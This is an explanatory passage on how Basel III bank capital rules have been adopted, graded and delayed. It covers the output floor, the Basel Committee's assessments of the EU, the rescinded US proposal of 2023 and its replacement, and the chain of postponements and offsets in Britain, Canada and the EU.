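Bank capital is the money that a bank's owners have put in or left in the business, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Many large banks calculate the risk weights with their own models, and in 2017 the Basel Committee found a "worrying degree of variability" in the results, according to *PS1/26* (2026) from the Prudential Regulation Authority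 (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm.

The final Basel III package, completed in 2017, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the "output floor", a bank must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the total from a standard formula. Suppose a bank's models give $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the formula gives $100 billion. The floor would raise the bank's total to $72.5 billion. If the minimum capital requirement were 10 percent of that total, the bank would need $7.25 billion of capital instead of $6 billion.

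The package also includes new rules for the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold for trading, because the 2008 crisis showed that banks had too little capital to absorb losses on them. Members first agreed to apply the trading rules by January 2022, then postponed the deadline to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

### Grades for governments

The committee's only real tool against a member that falls short is a published assessment. A team compares the member's rules with the standard, talks to officials and some banks, and grades each part on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". This review is much stricter than what AI companies face at the OECD, which publishes their reports without checking them. But the team judges only the rules, not how well the national supervisor applies them or whether any bank has enough capital.

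In December 2014, the Basel Committee gave the European Union an overall grade of "materially non-compliant", the second lowest. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) rated eight of fourteen components compliant and four largely compliant. The rules on banks' internal models for credit risk were materially non-compliant, mainly because of their treatment of loans to companies, small businesses and governments. The lowest grade went to an exemption that let banks hold no capital against the risk that certain derivatives lose value because the other party's credit weakens.

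*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that the United States was "largely compliant" and that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then, apart from the EU, was "compliant". At the time, the EU was home to 14 of the world's 30 most important banking groups and the United States to eight, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). The two members with the most of these groups therefore had the lowest grades. The committee said many of the members it assessed had already changed their rules in response, so the reviews did influence some governments.

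They influenced the EU slowly, if at all. The rating agency Fitch warned in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) that fixing all the major problems would require changes to EU law. The EU rewrote that law in 2024, adding the output floor and other limits on banks' models, and most of the changes took effect in January 2025. But this came ten years after the grade and followed a new international agreement, so the grade probably contributed little. The EU kept the exemption for derivatives and still treats government borrowers generously. Its 2026 changes to the trading rules set the probability of government default to zero in one of the calculations banks make with their own models.

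### The American proposal and its replacement

American regulators proposed their version of the final package in 2023, the year the trading rules were supposed to take effect. The plan, led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20 percent. The banks fought it in public. Canada's bank regulator, OSFI (2024), remarked with some surprise on the television advertisements and airport billboards in "a neighboring country". Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the banks also got Republicans in Congress and dozens of Democrats to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider, which delayed the process until Donald Trump returned to office.

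Barr gave up the post in early 2025, saying he wanted to avoid a legal fight with Trump. In March 2026, regulators formally rescinded the 2023 proposals and published new ones (Xu, *Regulators' Basel Pitch May Bring Banks Capital Relief*, 2026). The new plan would replace two sets of calculations with one for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026).

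The plan would also reduce the capital requirements that Barr had wanted to raise. Asharq Al-Awsat puts the cut for large banks at about 4.8 percent, while *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026), in the property industry newsletter Roundtable Weekly, puts it at 2.4 percent. They may be counting different parts of the plan. Either way, large banks would need roughly a fifth less capital than under the 2023 proposal, if the percentages start from a similar baseline. Barr, still a governor, opposed the plan and warned that it would make the financial system riskier.

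The rules were still not final in early December. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told a House committee that she expected to complete them soon, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. A lawsuit accuses her of meeting secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the proposal. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are unfinished (Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

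The committee's grades are poorly suited to defection by delay, because the committee cannot compare a member's rules with the standard until the member has written them. It can show on its website that the member is late. On 4 February 2025, the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the committee unanimously reaffirmed that they expected to implement Basel III "in full and consistently". Canada departed from this position eight days later.

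### The others wait for Washington

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | The EU delays its trading rules to January 2026 | Delay elsewhere, above all in the United States |
| July 2024 | Canada delays the next increase in its output floor by a year | Other countries' timetables |
| September 2024 | Britain delays the package by six months, to January 2026 | Responses to a consultation and other countries' timetables |
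| January 2025 | Britain delays it again, to January 2027 | Uncertainty about American plans, competitiveness and growth |
| February 2025 | Canada freezes its floor at 67.5 percent indefinitely | Uncertainty about when others will act |
| June 2025 | The EU delays its trading rules to January 2027 | Further delays in other major jurisdictions |
| July 2025 | Britain proposes to delay the rules on trading models to January 2028 | Uncertainty about other countries' rules |
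| June 2026 | The EU keeps the January 2027 date but offsets increases in capital for three years | Uncertainty and differences, particularly in the United States |

Officials were unusually frank about their reasons for delaying. The PRA said its January 2025 delay would allow "greater clarity to emerge about plans for its implementation in the United States". Canada's regulator, OSFI, said in its *Statement from the Superintendent of Financial Institutions* that it was committed to Basel III but would "not extend the implementation lead" it shared with a few others. In the announcement that postponed the EU's trading rules for a second time, financial services commissioner Maria Luis Albuquerque promised that the EU would not join "a race-to-the-bottom" (European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025)).

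Jurisdictions also cited delays elsewhere to justify their own. Investment Executive's *OSFI delays Basel capital rule change* notes that Canada first postponed the rules after the EU did, and that the EU had cited the United States. By June 2025, the EU was citing postponements in both Britain and the United States to justify its own delay, according to MLex's *Text postponing Basel III bank trading rules to 2027 published* (2025).

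The EU had prepared for this in its 2024 law, which requires the Commission to monitor other countries. If they deviate significantly, the Commission may postpone the trading rules for up to two years and soften them for up to three. It has now used both powers in full.

### How far this was imitation

Bank regulators named the United States in official documents, which is the most direct evidence of imitation in any of these cases. By contrast, no Chinese official appears to have cited an earlier precedent for the reactor sales to Pakistan.

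Their stated reasons may still be incomplete. A regulator whose own banks are complaining has a motive to blame Washington for a delay. White and Tabahriti of Reuters report that Britain's Labour government had been calling on regulators to be less averse to risk and to support growth in the financial sector. The EU also wanted its banks to be more competitive. Britain and the EU might have delayed some of the rules even if the Americans had been on time.

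But domestic pressure does not explain well which rules the EU delayed. It applied the lending rules in January 2025, although the United States had not adopted its own version, and delayed only the trading rules. Banks in Paris and New York compete for the same trades, but a small manufacturer in Bavaria is unlikely to borrow from a bank in Ohio. Britain also delayed its rules on trading models the longest. American delay seems to have mattered most where business could easily move to American banks.

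Some members went ahead even with the trading rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) names Canada and Japan as early adopters. India issued its final version in September 2026, to take effect in April 2027 (ANI's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks* (2026)). Britain also stopped waiting and went ahead with most of the package. It published final rules in January 2026, two months before the new American proposal, to take effect in January 2027.

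Several members relaxed their own compliance, which is the punishment in the repeated game described earlier, but this put little pressure on the United States. It removed any advantage American banks would have had over more tightly regulated foreign rivals, but gave the American government no reason to regret its delay. The other regulators were protecting their own banks, and nothing suggests that they expected to change American policy.

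### Adopting a rule and cancelling its effect

Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls the EU's latest measure a delay. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* instead describes temporary changes to rules that will apply from 2027, unless the European Parliament or member governments object. Banks will calculate their trading risks by the new method, but any bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier, recalculated every three months, that offsets the increase until the end of 2029. The EU will therefore have adopted the text of the standard without yet making any bank hold more capital because of it.

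Britain did something similar on a smaller scale. It removed a discount on capital requirements for loans to small businesses and infrastructure projects, then added adjustments so that the overall requirements for those loans would not rise.

Temporary relief may also lead to permanent changes. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would start work on new trading rules to keep European banks on an equal footing with American ones. By December the Commission was likely to drop one rebate from the final version, but dealers were asking for another reduction for holding assets whose losses may not coincide (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, Wilkes, 2026).

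### How much of the standard survived

According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), bank capital is expected to remain "substantially higher" than before the 2008 crisis even after the proposed cuts, because earlier reforms raised its quantity and quality. Since 2023, the dispute has been over the last part of a much larger set of reforms.

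Some of the delays also have less effect than they appear to. Britain postponed the start of its rules twice but shortened the transition each time, so it still expects to apply them fully by January 2030, as first planned. In the example above, Canada's frozen floor of 67.5 percent would require $6.75 billion of capital, achieving 60 percent of the increase the full floor would bring.

Canada's banks, however, had already received relief in return for the floor. The package abolished a 6 percent addition to their modelled risk-weighted assets, which reduced the total by about C$90 billion. OSFI estimated that the full floor would add back about C$85 billion, so the reforms would leave Canadian requirements roughly unchanged. Freezing the floor let the banks keep all of the relief but postponed part of the increase meant to offset it.

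A high capital total can also hide too little protection against a specific risk. The trading rules address a kind of loss that banks were unprepared for in 2008, and capital requirements based on older measurements may again be too low to cover it. Nobody will know how much harm the delay has done until markets fall sharply.

### Markets and national supervisors

Investors have their own reasons to want the standard. Fitch argued in 2014 that consistent rules would make banks easier to compare and help restore confidence in their risk-weighted figures. OSFI also cites research showing that when requirements rise, banks with little capital to spare tend to lose market share to those with more, which rewards a bank for staying well above the minimum. But the reward was evidently too small to make American banks welcome the 2023 proposal.

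National supervisors have the legal power that the committee lacks. The PRA sets additional requirements for individual banks, and OSFI sets a buffer for Canada's largest banks twice a year. When OSFI froze the output floor, it said it could adjust that buffer if conditions warranted, so it could offset a weaker international rule with a domestic one.

The Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, so it can find weaknesses that an assessment of the written rules would miss, regardless of progress in the Basel negotiations. But a national supervisor can also loosen its own tests. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to average the test results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging should make capital requirements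 steadier, but it will also delay the full effect of a bad result.
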